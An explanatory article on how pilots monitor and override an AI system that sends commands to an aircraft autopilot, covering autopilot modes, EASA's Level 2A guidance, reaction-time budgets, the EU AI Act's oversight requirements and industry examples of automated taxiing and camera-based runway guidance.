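# Human control when an AI commands the autopilot: monitoring, override and how they fail

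## How an AI can command an autopilot

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to reach or hold targets such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. Pilots choose those targets themselves or load a route into a navigation computer that supplies them. An artificial intelligence (AI) system could also send the autopilot targets or changes of setting. European aviation guidance provides for such systems under the name Level 2A, or human-AI cooperation, on condition that the pilot monitors everything the AI system does and can override it at any time, for example by disengaging the autopilot.

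Whether a pilot can meet that condition depends on how the cockpit equipment works and how much time the pilot has to respond to a wrong command. Most of the accident evidence comes from conventional automation, which contains no machine learning. That evidence is still relevant because an AI system commanding an autopilot would use the same equipment, with the same pilots in the cockpit.

### Targets, modes and thrust

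*Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009) for pilots of light aircraft, explains the basics. The pilot gives the autopilot a target and a mode. The target is a number, such as an altitude of 5,000 ft or a heading of 270°. The mode is the rule the autopilot follows at that moment, such as holding an altitude, turning to a heading or climbing at a set rate. On an airliner, the pilots set both with knobs and buttons on a panel just below the windscreen, often called the mode control panel. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) gives an everyday example from a Boeing 757 captain's report. On receiving clearance for an approach at 10,000 ft, the first officer selected 6,100 ft on this panel.

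The same number can make the aircraft fly differently in different modes. In heading mode the autopilot ignores any route stored in the navigation computer and holds the selected heading, in the FAA handbook's words, "until fuel starvation". Some modes can also be armed to take over later. A pilot who wants to climb to 7,000 ft may engage vertical speed mode, which sets the rate of climb, with altitude mode armed to take over near 7,000 ft. For a short time between the two modes, the autopilot is capturing the altitude. Changing a setting during the capture usually cancels it, and the aircraft then keeps climbing through 7,000 ft.

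Pilots therefore need to know which mode is active. A display called the mode annunciator shows them, usually along the top of the main flight display. One version in the handbook shows engaged modes in green and armed modes in white. The position of a switch is less reliable, because pressing a button only requests a mode and the autopilot may not enter it. Under US rules, which the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) explains to manufacturers, switch position does not count as an indication of mode.

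An autopilot that controls only pitch and roll can use pitch to hold an altitude or an airspeed, but not both at once, and it does not set engine thrust. On many light aircraft the pilot sets the thrust. The FAA warns that if the pilot levels off from a descent without restoring cruise power, the aircraft can stall, because the autopilot keeps raising the nose to hold the altitude. Airliners have an autothrottle (the FAA's term is autothrust) that sets thrust automatically, and pilots can engage or disengage it independently of the autopilot.

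The autopilot and autothrottle have separate off switches. The current US regulation, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, requires quick-disengagement controls for both at each pilot's seat. The autopilot button is on the control wheel, or on the sidestick in aircraft that have one, and the autothrottle button is on the thrust levers.

### One command, from the AI system to the wing

Suppose an aircraft is flying north at a steady altitude and an onboard AI system, using weather radar, selects a left turn to 270°, due west, to avoid a storm. The AI system sends the autopilot a heading target of 270° and, if another mode is active, a command to switch to heading mode. The remaining steps are the same as those the FAA handbook describes for a pilot turning the heading knob.

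The flight director, the computing part of the system, reads the current heading and bank angle. It calculates the direction and size of the turn and sets a bank angle, usually 30° or less. The autopilot then sends electrical signals to its servos, the small electromechanical devices that move the control surfaces. The ailerons on the wings deflect and the aircraft banks left. Instruments feed the new heading and bank angle back to the flight director, which levels the wings as the heading approaches 270°. The aircraft then flies west until another command arrives.

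After the first step, this sequence is the same no matter who chose the number. Autopilots have long worked this way. A flight management system, the navigation computer on most airliners, already sends them guidance commands for navigation and speed. The FAA treats route planning as outside the autopilot system and the link that carries the commands as inside it. An AI system could send commands in a similar way, but they would come from a model trained on data, and a pilot may find them harder to explain than commands based on a stored list of waypoints.

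The autopilot puts some limits on what a bad command can do. Most designs restrict pitch and bank, and US rules for large aircraft require protection against unsafe speeds. Simpler equipment offers less protection. According to the handbook, a light aircraft will fly itself into a stall if the pilot selects a climb steeper than the engine can sustain. Even the better protections limit only how the aircraft manoeuvres, not where it goes, so they would not prevent a gentle turn toward a mountain.

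### Advising, setting targets, moving the controls

An AI system could also advise the pilot instead of commanding the autopilot, or bypass the autopilot entirely. An advisory system would display "turn left to 270°" and leave the pilot to do it. Cockpits have long had a conventional equivalent, the flight director. When the autopilot is off, the flight director draws bars on the attitude display, and the pilot flies by hand to keep the aircraft symbol on them. When the autopilot is on, it follows the same guidance. The FAA lists confusing these two states and blindly following the bars as common errors. If the pilot stops checking the advice, it can have much of the effect of a command.

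When an AI system sets autopilot targets, the aircraft responds before the pilot has done anything. An AI system that moves the controls itself also does the autopilot's work. It may lack the autopilot's limits on bank and pitch unless its designers build them in, and the button that disconnects the autopilot will not stop the AI system unless the designers connect the button to it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* classifies systems differently. It uses four functions that automation can take over, taken from a research paper published in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A system that only supports the pilot's decision belongs in Level 1. One that carries out actions automatically belongs in Level 2 or above, depending on how much authority (the power to decide without another's approval)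 the pilot keeps. The classification does not depend on where a command enters the aircraft, so a system that sets targets and one that moves the ailerons could fall in the same level, even though stopping one may be quite different for a pilot from stopping the other.

### Four conditions for control

"The pilot can override it" bundles together several things that can fail separately. The following four conditions are a way of ordering the evidence, and no authority has published them as a standard. The pilot has control over an AI system's commands if the pilot can:

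- see each command and its effect;
- judge the command in time;
- stop it with one immediate action that reaches everything the system controls;
- fly on safely afterwards.

The FAA reports from service experience that mode annunciations alone may not alert the crew to a change, especially when workload is high, and it recommends an additional alert where missing the change would be dangerous. It also calls for a clear indication when a pilot's own commands conflict, as when the pilot selects a climb and then an altitude below the aircraft. An AI system adds a second source of commands, so the pilot's commands could also conflict with the AI's. The annunciator on a conventional aircraft shows the mode and the target, but a pilot would also want to know whether the AI system had just changed them.

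To judge a command, the pilot needs something to compare it with, such as the air traffic controller's clearance or a chart. The FAA handbook describes a useful habit of engaging the flight director first, reading from its bars the guidance the autopilot will follow, and engaging the autopilot only if that guidance agrees with one's own idea of the manoeuvre. When an AI system sends targets to an autopilot already in use, the pilot has to check them while the aircraft is turning. Designers could let the pilot check first by showing each command a few seconds before it takes effect, though this would delay the aircraft's response.

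If one action is to stop everything, it must do more than disconnect the autopilot. When an AI system commands both the autopilot and the autothrottle, pressing the button on the control wheel may leave the autothrottle engaged. The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore (CAAS) describes this hazard in conventional aircraft, where a crew makes a manual input that would have been right with the automation off, but the autothrottle is still engaged. EASA's examples of AI functions include an assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach, which disconnecting the autopilot would not by itself stop. Unless disengagement also blocks the AI system's next command at the source, a new target could be waiting when the pilot switches the autopilot back on. The FAA already asks for precautions with conventional autopilots that adopt a preselected heading on engagement, to ensure that the heading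 matches the crew's current intent.

Override, in the broad sense, is any action that makes the pilot's command prevail, including disengagement. The FAA defines it more narrowly, as opposing an engaged function without first switching it off. In either case, the pilot must then fly the aircraft, which may be in an awkward state. The FAA describes cases in which an autopilot worked normally but at the limit of its authority for a long period, compensating for something such as uneven ice on the wings, without the crew knowing. When it disengaged, the imbalance could roll the aircraft abruptly. A takeover is the whole transition from automatic to manual control, and it ends only when the pilot has regained a safe path.

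CAAS describes a review of 50 cases in conventional aircraft in which pilots failed to return the aircraft to the desired path in good time. It names two root causes: inadequate training and knowledge of the system, and automation that unexpectedly did not suit the flight situation. The review appears to include only events that had already gone badly, so it can't be used to estimate how often crews succeed. It does show that pilots who have the controls to hand may still not use them in time.

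### The time budget

Time runs through all four conditions, and a simple inequality expresses the requirement:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to recover < time to harm

Both sides start at the moment of the wrong command. Noticing ends when the pilot realises something is wrong. Deciding means choosing a response, acting means pressing the button or moving the controls, and recovery is the time the aircraft needs to return to a safe path.

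If an AI system commands a descent of 2,000 ft per minute when an aircraft is 1,000 ft above level ground, and the descent begins at once, the aircraft will hit the ground in half a minute unless someone intervenes. The figures given below for the pilot are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| | Pilot notices early | Pilot notices late |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 s | 20 s |
| Decide | 3 s | 3 s |
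| Act | 2 s | 2 s |
| Recover | 8 s | 8 s |
| Total | 23 s | 33 s |
| Time to the ground | 30 s | 30 s |
| Result | 7 s to spare | 3 s too long |

The override works equally well in both columns. Deciding, acting and recovering take 13 seconds, which leaves the pilot less than 17 seconds to notice the problem. If the same descent starts at 500 ft, the aircraft is 15 seconds from the ground, so the pilot has less than two seconds to notice. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because the descent slows during the recovery, but rising ground would make it too optimistic.

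To assess an autopilot failure in certification tests, the FAA divides the event into the failure itself, the pilot's recognition of it, the reaction time and the recovery. In climb, cruise and descent, the test pilot waits three seconds after the point of recognition before starting to recover. On approach the wait is one second, because the FAA assumes that a pilot so close to landing is watching the instruments carefully. In the last part of a landing, for example below 80 ft, the FAA allows for no delay. These delays are reasonable if the pilot is monitoring, as the tests assume, but a pilot whose attention has drifted may take much longer to recognize the failure.

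The FAA also uses the test result to set a minimum height for using the autopilot. On an approach without vertical guidance, an autopilot that lacks protection against failures typically may not be used below 50 ft above the runway or twice the height the aircraft loses in the failure test, whichever is greater. If the aircraft loses 100 ft in the test, the pilot must have the autopilot off by 200 ft. A regulator could similarly bar an AI system from giving commands wherever harm could follow too quickly for a person to step in.

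How long a crew takes to notice an error depends heavily on the kind of error. The FAA distinguishes a "hardover", a sudden and obvious control movement, from a "slowover", a gradual departure that crews do not readily detect. It warns that a slow sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant time. A wrong target from an AI system could be harder still to catch, because the autopilot would fly it smoothly and the annunciator would correctly show the mode and the target value. Altitude alerts would not necessarily help, because they sound as the aircraft approaches or leaves the *selected* altitude, even if the AI system selected the wrong one. The pilot would have to remember the altitude the controller had cleared, and the FAA notes from incident reports that pilots of conventional aircraft sometimes stop keeping track of altitude and simply listen for the chime.

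## The European rule on monitoring and override

The condition attached to Level 2A comes from guidance that is not yet law. EASA published it in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, for applicants, the companies that seek approval for a system (EASA, 2024). EASA describes the objectives as usable but not definitive. It may still refer to them in the documents that govern an individual certification, so they can affect a particular project. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), certification projects were already using its first concept papers in 2023, through special conditions.

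### The levels and the pilot's authority

EASA divides its three AI levels into six classes. The end user in the table is the person who operates the system in service, here the pilot.

| AI level | Function of the AI system | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports acquiring and analysing information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
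| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable |

Under directed control, the end user can actively monitor the tasks given to the AI system, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Under supervised control, the end user can still monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the AI system makes some decisions relatively independently, and the user and system maintain a shared picture of the situation. The end user oversees a safeguarded system more loosely and can override selected decisions and actions after an alert, when safety or security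 requires it. A non-supervised system has no end user in the operation, so nobody can override it.

The pilot can intervene in any action at both Level 2A and Level 2B, but only Level 2A requires that the pilot also be able to check every decision. A Level 2A system therefore has no authority of its own, as EASA uses the term. It may act before the pilot approves, but the pilot's decision always prevails.

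### Where Level 2A begins and ends

At Level 1B, the AI system offers several options or a single suggestion, such as a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends. EASA's Level 2A includes systems that carry out a course of action the pilot has chosen, such as the assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach, and systems that also make the decision.

EASA uses landing as an example of an automatic decision. At decision height, a set height near the end of an approach, the crew must either continue to the runway or go around (abandon the landing and climb away). An AI system could make that choice and still belong in Level 2A, as long as the pilot fully monitors it and can go around even after the system has decided to continue an automatic landing.

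This is one of the easiest cases for the pilot, who knows in advance when the decision will come, has only two options, and has trained to go around. At a decision height of 200 ft, an aircraft descending at 700 ft per minute is about 17 seconds from the ground, which is enough time for a pilot who is ready. An AI system that sends headings and altitudes to an autopilot in cruise could issue any of a wide range of commands at any moment. The pilot would usually have more time, but no fixed point at which to check.

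The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is less clear than it appears in the table. EASA writes in its overview of the levels that the end user implements all actions at Level 1, but a later note allows some automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. Suppose an AI system suggests a heading of 270°, the pilot presses "accept", and the system loads the heading into the autopilot. The system would be Level 2A under the overview, because it carries out the pilot's decision automatically, but it could be Level 1B under the later note. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, so the system would probably be classified as Level 2A.

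That answer groups together two designs that make very different demands on a pilot. In the first, the pilot must accept each heading before the aircraft turns, so the aircraft stays on its old heading if the pilot is inattentive. In the second, the AI system sends the heading at once and the pilot may cancel it, so without the pilot's attention the aircraft makes whatever turn the system selected. Both designs can meet the definition of directed control, but only the second relies on the pilot to catch an error after the aircraft has begun to respond.

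At the upper boundary, a Level 2B system can take over some decision-making authority and renegotiate the division of work during the flight. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew, which shares goals with the pilot and discusses strategy in ordinary spoken language. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, treats the step from 2A to 2B as the critical threshold, because beyond it AI may no longer be "just more automation". That is reasonable for questions about how people and machines work together, but for the narrower problem of stopping a wrong command, the important step comes earlier, when the aircraft can start to respond before the pilot has agreed.

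Level 3A begins where the person can no longer intervene in everything. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and terminates one drone's flight after an alert.

### What the designer has to provide

EASA describes Level 2A decisions and actions as "fully monitored and overridable by the end user". Its human-factors objectives require the AI system at this level to give relevant and timely feedback, so that the end user can double-check or veto any decision or action. EASA takes the idea from the "two man rule" of current operations, under which one person checks certain decisions or actions of another. This catches errors and keeps the person checking aware of what the other is doing. The AI system should give feedback through a sense the pilot isn't already using, for example with a visual or tactile signal when the pilot is listening to something else.

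The time allowed for a veto must suit how much information the pilot has to take in and how critical the action is. EASA does not set this time in seconds, whereas the FAA's tests of autopilot failures use fixed delays of one or three seconds. A general requirement can cover many kinds of equipment, but each applicant must then argue that its own interval is long enough.

Feedback tells the pilot what the system is doing, but the pilot may also need to know why in order to judge whether it is right. EASA calls the system's ability to provide this information operational explainability. It considers an explanation relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. The explanation might include the system's goal, the features of the situation it took into account, the trade-offs it made and the source of its data. For a turn to avoid a storm,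 a useful explanation could be a line showing the storm's position and its source, the aircraft's own radar. The pilot could compare that with the radar display in a few seconds.

EASA wants the pilot to have information before an AI system takes an action that affects the conduct of the flight. If the system can lower the undercarriage, for instance, the crew should know beforehand and be able to refuse, because lowering the wheels changes the aircraft's performance. The more the information concerns short-term tactics, the stronger the case for giving it before the action. A new heading or altitude is a short-term tactical change, so on EASA's reasoning the pilot should normally see the target before the autopilot starts to follow it.

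EASA makes an exception for time-critical situations, in which it sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation. This is reasonable, because reading an explanation takes up some of the available time. But it leaves the pilot with the least information when a wrong command would do harm soonest, and the pilot must judge the command from the target and the aircraft's movement alone.

EASA's guidance is harder to defend where it allows the amount of detail in an explanation to depend on how much the end user trusts the system. Its reasoning is that a person who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation. But trust is not evidence that a given command is correct, and a pilot who has seen hundreds of good commands may be the one who most needs a reason to check again. EASA (2026) acknowledges the danger in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warning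 that operators may over-trust a system's outputs as well as under-trust them.

#### Who does what

EASA distinguishes between the allocation scheme, which is all the tasks an AI system may ever receive, and the allocation pattern, which is the tasks it has at a given time. In EASA's example, an AI system in charge of altitude might be able to move the horizontal control surfaces, extend or retract the flaps, set a reference altitude and engage the autopilot, and set thrust. In cruise it might only manage speed to maintain altitude, while in the initial climb it might also control flaps, ailerons and thrust.

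At Level 2A the designer defines the patterns for dividing tasks between the person and the AI system in advance. At Level 2B the pattern can change in response to events. The person and the AI system may each hold several tasks, but never the same task at the same time. This rule protects against both operating the same control at once, and it means that an override must transfer the whole task to the pilot. If a pilot takes back control of altitude while the AI system still sets the thrust, the pilot may control only part of the task.

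Even when the patterns are predefined, the pilot still has to know which one is in force. In EASA's altitude example, the AI system has different controls in the climb and in the cruise, though its overall purpose is the same. A pilot could mistake the pattern, just as pilots of conventional aircraft can mistake the autopilot's mode, and would need an equally clear display of it.

#### Alerts, errors and training

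Designers must define the operational domain, the conditions in which the AI system is designed to work. EASA expects monitors to check in service whether conditions remain within acceptable limits and whether the system's confidence in its output is high enough. The end user should learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct the situation, and should be trained to respond to the monitors' outputs. These monitors would help if the system encountered weather unlike anything in its training data, but they might not catch a wrong heading that it selected with high confidence in ordinary conditions.

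For abnormal situations, EASA wants an AI system to identify whether it has stopped working, is working but giving inappropriate output, or is working with unreliable inputs. It should then give the pilot a diagnosis, propose a response and report the likely consequences. The response may be to withdraw the AI system from use. EASA recognises that switching it off has operational consequences, some of them unknown to the end user. A pilot who disconnects an AI system to stop one bad command may also lose information or functions it was supplying.

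These objectives on diagnosis apply to Level 2B, because EASA expects Level 2A systems to be about as complex as Level 1 systems. The Concept Paper also has general sections on managing errors and failures. Still, even a fairly simple AI system can produce a wrong target, and the pilot would benefit from knowing whether a sensor or the model was at fault before deciding whether to switch the system back on.

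EASA counts training as a kind of explanation given in advance. A pilot who has learned how the AI system works can interpret its behaviour in flight without a message for every action, which EASA calls latent explainability. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, however, argues that the system's calculations are so opaque that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow them unless the system also supplies explanations. The two positions are compatible if training teaches the pilot what the system usually does and where it tends to fail, and the display explains the particular decision. Training alone would be weak support for a pilot who has to check every decision.

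### Limits on the first approvals

EASA does not intend to apply these objectives to the most critical equipment straight away. Aircraft developers give each piece of hardware or software a development assurance level, from A, for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, down through B, C and D as the possible effects become milder. At first, EASA will not accept AI components at levels A or B if they use supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples. It will accept components that use unsupervised learning, which relies on unlabelled data, only at level D. It will also not allow the level to be reduced for items inside the AI component until there is more experience with the technology.

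An AI system whose wrong command could destroy the aircraft, with no independent safeguard, would therefore be too critical for early approval. An applicant might argue that the pilot is a safeguard, because the pilot would notice the command and override it. The consequences would then look milder, and a less demanding level, which requires the developer to check the AI system less rigorously, might seem to be enough. If the assumption about the pilot is too optimistic, both the pilot's override and the developer's checks offer less protection than they appear to.

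EASA also restricts Issue 02 to models that the developer has frozen at the time of approval. This excludes models that continue to learn in service, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error with rewards. Freezing helps with monitoring because pilots fly with the same system they trained on. However, EASA notes that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context and data quality, which freezing does not prevent. It lists "data drift" among the things that authorities should ask about after a system enters service.

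### Can a pilot do what the rule requires?

EASA writes in its 2026 conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It calls for a clear and workable role for the human that includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants whether this role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

The definition of directed control does not settle this, because it describes a capability to check and intervene. A pilot with a good display and a working disconnect button has that capability even when not looking at the display. The definition would protect people only if applicants had to show that ordinary crews notice wrong commands early enough, including late in a long flight after hours without trouble. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* similarly describes European principles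 of oversight in general as sound but unlikely to be enough on their own. It proposes 165 detailed requirements to supplement them, which design teams have applied to two cockpit prototypes and one for an air traffic control tower. Those trials indicate that designers can use the list, but do not show that it prevents accidents.

The same paper reports that a sudden event that startles a pilot usually disrupts the pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, which helps show how far capability and performance can diverge. In the earlier example of a wrong descent from 1,000 ft, the aircraft was 30 seconds from the ground and the pilot needed 13 seconds to decide, act and recover. If the descent startled the pilot into doing nothing useful for 20 seconds, the pilot would need 33 seconds in total, three more than were available. This is a pessimistic case, because a startled pilot might well act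 sooner, but the system would satisfy the words "overridable at any time" throughout.

#### Monitoring without a shared picture

EASA writes that cooperation at Level 2A "does not imply a shared situation awareness", and that communication is not a paramount capability for it. This is compatible in principle with the demand for full monitoring, although the two seem to conflict. Shared awareness requires the pilot and the AI to exchange and align their understanding of the situation, while monitoring requires only that the pilot understands it adequately. Pilots have always monitored conventional autopilots, which have no situation awareness to share.

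A conventional autopilot holding 270° follows a number that the pilot entered or can trace to a stored route. An AI system, however, selects 270° for a reason, and the pilot cannot check the choice without knowing that reason. The system may have detected a storm that the pilot has not noticed, while the pilot may have heard a controller forbid turns to the west, an instruction the system cannot receive. Each would be acting sensibly on incomplete information. The feedback that EASA requires could alert the pilot to the storm if it includes the reason for the turn. But EASA's description of cooperation offers only the pilot's veto to deal with the system's ignorance of the controller's instruction.

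Level 2A works best when the pilot already has most of the information the AI system uses. The pilot becomes less able to verify the system's decisions as it relies more on information the pilot lacks. This is a problem for directed control, because that extra information would often be the reason for installing the system. EASA expects AI systems to monitor more parameters than a person can, and faster.

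#### Accountability and the fixed level

EASA holds that the end user "consistently remains accountable for the operations" at Level 2, and that accountability is divided as it is in current practice. It leaves the harder discussion for Level 3, where authority passes to the machine. Holding the pilot accountable at Level 2 is fair as long as the pilot could have prevented the outcome. If the AI system gave a wrong command that had to be corrected within ten seconds, and an attentive pilot needed fifteen, the pilot had full authority but could not have acted in time. EASA's rule assigns accountability by level and leaves that case open. How courts divide blame between a person and a manufacturer is a separate matter, and the evidence on it comes from cars.

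The level stays the same throughout a flight. The applicant assigns it once, based on the highest capability the AI system offers, and justifies the choice. The level then helps determine which objectives apply. EASA contrasts this with schemes in which the level of automation changes with the phase of flight or after a failure. A fixed level is a sensible way to decide how much evidence to demand, and basing it on the highest capability is cautious.

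The Level 2A label is less informative about any particular moment. An AI system may be at Level 2A both in cruise, where the pilot has minutes to question a heading, and close to the ground, where the pilot has seconds. The pilot has "full" authority in both cases. EASA addresses this difference separately by requiring the applicant to write a concept of operations that covers the conditions of use, the limitations and the degraded modes. An applicant could use this document to bar the AI system from sending altitude commands below a certain height. The safety of a Level 2A system would then depend largely on the document, and the label would give a pilot or passenger little idea of how safe the system is.

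### From guidance to law

EASA's guidance has a counterpart in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

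Article 14 is more explicit than the definition of Level 2A about automation bias and about stopping the system. It requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and it requires that stopping the system lead to a safe state. The second requirement is demanding for an aircraft, which cannot halt in the air. If a pilot disconnects an AI system halfway through a descent, the autopilot may continue toward the last altitude it received. The definition of Level 2A is stricter about scope, because it covers every decision and action, without a qualification about what is proportionate.

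An aircraft maker does not have to comply with Article 14 directly. Under Article 108 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, which include Article 14, into account when it makes rules under the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA described the same route in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and named airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft as the areas concerned. Because the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, it has room to adapt them, and the effect on a cockpit depends on the aviation rules that follow.

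EASA is preparing the rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. According to the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on Issue 02, starting with a general framework and then changing the rules for individual areas. The regulations that EASA intends to amend include those on initial airworthiness, air operations and aircrew. All three matter for override, because a pilot's ability to disconnect the system in time depends on the design of the disconnect button, on procedures and on training.

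The first result was NPA 2025-07, a proposal EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications responding to Chapter III, Section 2, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2, including human factors, and is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning.

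Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments, so it was not yet clear how objections to the provisions on human oversight might change the text. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a position paper from the European and international associations of airline pilots, had already set out their general position that AI must support pilots and not replace them, and that humans must retain "full control and accountability in all operations". Full control fits Level 2A, where the pilot keeps full authority, but is hard to reconcile with Level 2B, where EASA describes the pilot's authority as partial. By insisting on accountability, the paper accepts the burden that the rule places on pilots, which gives its demands for transparent systems and for training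 that preserves core pilot skills a basis beyond professional interest.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. It had not published the proposal when AVweb reported from EASA's AI conference in Cologne in September. Until it does, the general requirement for oversight is not connected to the rules for a particular cockpit.

#### The wording in proposed Issue 03

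In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03, and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules or knowledge) and Level 3, in which the end user may be remote or absent.

EASA's short descriptions of Level 2 have changed little. In 2023, when it released the draft of Issue 02 for comment, EASA described automatic decision-making "under the oversight of a human end user", and its 2026 conference paper still refers to automatic decisions or actions "under human oversight". EASA is stricter in the full text of Issue 02, where it gives the end user "full oversight and override capability" at any time, but also describes a "partial release of authority" to the system.

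The draft of Issue 03 appears to keep the override. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that people remain in control of a Level 2 system and may overrule it whenever they choose. It quotes the phrase "progressive release of partial authority" from the draft. If the post is accurate, the main change is the word "progressive", which suggests a gradual transfer across the sub-levels. The draft would then be more explicit about the move toward greater machine authority, but the pilot would keep the veto at Level 2A. A blog post is weak evidence for the wording of a regulation, though, and EASA may still revise the draft after the consultation.

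The same post describes two forms of oversight intended to satisfy Article 14 at Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system emulates a human overseer. Delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which refers to oversight by natural persons. The blogger also reports that a system that makes operations demonstrably safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. Issue 02 allows no such reduction inside an AI component.

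The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out general principles instead of basing approval on a scale of human and machine authority, as EASA does. These principles include working within existing aviation safety requirements, introducing AI step by step, and separating "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. The roadmap also cautions against treating AI as a person and describes it as a tool for which people are responsible, whereas EASA refers to human-AI teaming. For an AI system that commands an autopilot, the American approach would put more weight on the existing rules for the equipment, including quick disengagement and the pilot's ability to overpower an engaged autopilot.

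## Camera-guided taxiing and landing

EASA tested its guidance on worked examples from industry, published in an annex to Issue 02. Two of them involve aircraft that use cameras or lasers to navigate on or near the ground. In one, an experimental Boeing system taxies the aircraft while the crew watches. In the other, a landing aid from the Swiss company Daedalean shows the pilot where the runway is while the pilot flies. EASA wrote in 2024 that most of industry's proposals were for Level 1 and that there was no compelling example of Level 2 outside research. The two examples are therefore better evidence of how designers intend the pilot's check to work than of how it works with ordinary crews.

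### Taxiing with the crew as monitors

Before an airliner taxies, a ground controller tells the crew by radio which route to take. Boeing's system listens for the flight's call sign, interprets the controller's clearance and reads it back. Once the crew has confirmed the clearance, the system plans a route on an airport map and displays it. The aircraft moves only after the crew has checked the route and activated the system.

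Suppose a baggage tractor stops on the taxiway ahead. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects it. Boeing planned to add cameras to identify obstacles and help predict their movements. Software locates and tracks the taxiway centreline and the tractor. The system then decides whether to stop, follow the obstacle or go around it. It sends commands to the aircraft's existing control systems, which turn them into thrust, nosewheel steering and braking. Those control systems also move the pilots' controls to match, which gives the crew a second sign of what the automation is doing.

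The pilot who would normally steer the aircraft monitors the system instead. The crew can amend the route, override the system or disconnect it at any time, but EASA's example does not specify which control they would use. Because the system operates thrust, steering and brakes together, disconnecting it would have to release all three at once. The pilot would still have to stop the aircraft.

EASA's example gives 30 knots as the usual speed limit for taxiing traffic, and 10 knots in turns. Assuming, for illustration, that the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, it needs about 60 m to stop from 30 knots. If the system misses a vehicle 150 m ahead, the crew has about six seconds to notice, decide and start braking at 30 knots, and almost 28 seconds at 10 knots. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a taxiing aircraft can stop, though stopping on an active runway would create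 a new danger.

In its example, EASA assigns the system to Level 2A because it moves the aircraft, which rules out Level 1, and because its task stays the same throughout, which distinguishes it from Level 2B. The one gap in human authority is that the system reads the clearance back to the controller without asking the crew first. EASA acknowledges that this gives the crew only partial authority, as at Level 2B, but keeps the system at Level 2A because it reasons that a system belongs in the level it most resembles. This is hard to reconcile with EASA's advice elsewhere to assume the higher level when in doubt. The crew and the controller can both hear and correct a wrong readback, but an applicant could use the same argument for an automatic step with worse consequences.

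The crew's approval of the route is the strongest safeguard in this design, because it comes before the aircraft moves. It is less clear whether the crew must approve the new route if the controller changes the clearance during taxi. In EASA's scenario, the system adjusts the route and reads back the change, with no mention of a second approval, but under a separate list of responsibilities, the system asks for approval before executing a route. The same list makes the pilot responsible for deciding whether conditions are suitable for automatic taxiing. To do that well, the pilot would need to know how rain, snow or low sun affects the sensors.

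Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine aircraft, at NASA's Ames Research Center. Boeing says its partnership with EASA aims to test the future requirements for machine learning, so the demonstrations are more relevant to whether developers can meet those requirements than to how well crews monitor the system.

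### How Daedalean's system finds a runway

Daedalean's system gives a pilot guidance like that of an instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark the correct approach path, but it needs no equipment on the ground. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and its flight tests. Daedalean staff wrote the report in a joint project with the FAA, so the developer assessed its own product, though FAA pilots flew along as observers.

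A camera takes six pictures a second. One neural network finds runways in the full picture, and the pilot or the flight plan selects the right runway. A second network takes a 128-by-128-pixel crop of the picture and outputs six numbers that describe the runway's position and angles in the image. Conventional software uses these numbers to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the runway, and a filter smooths the results. The display shows how far the aircraft is left or right of the approach path and how far above or below it.

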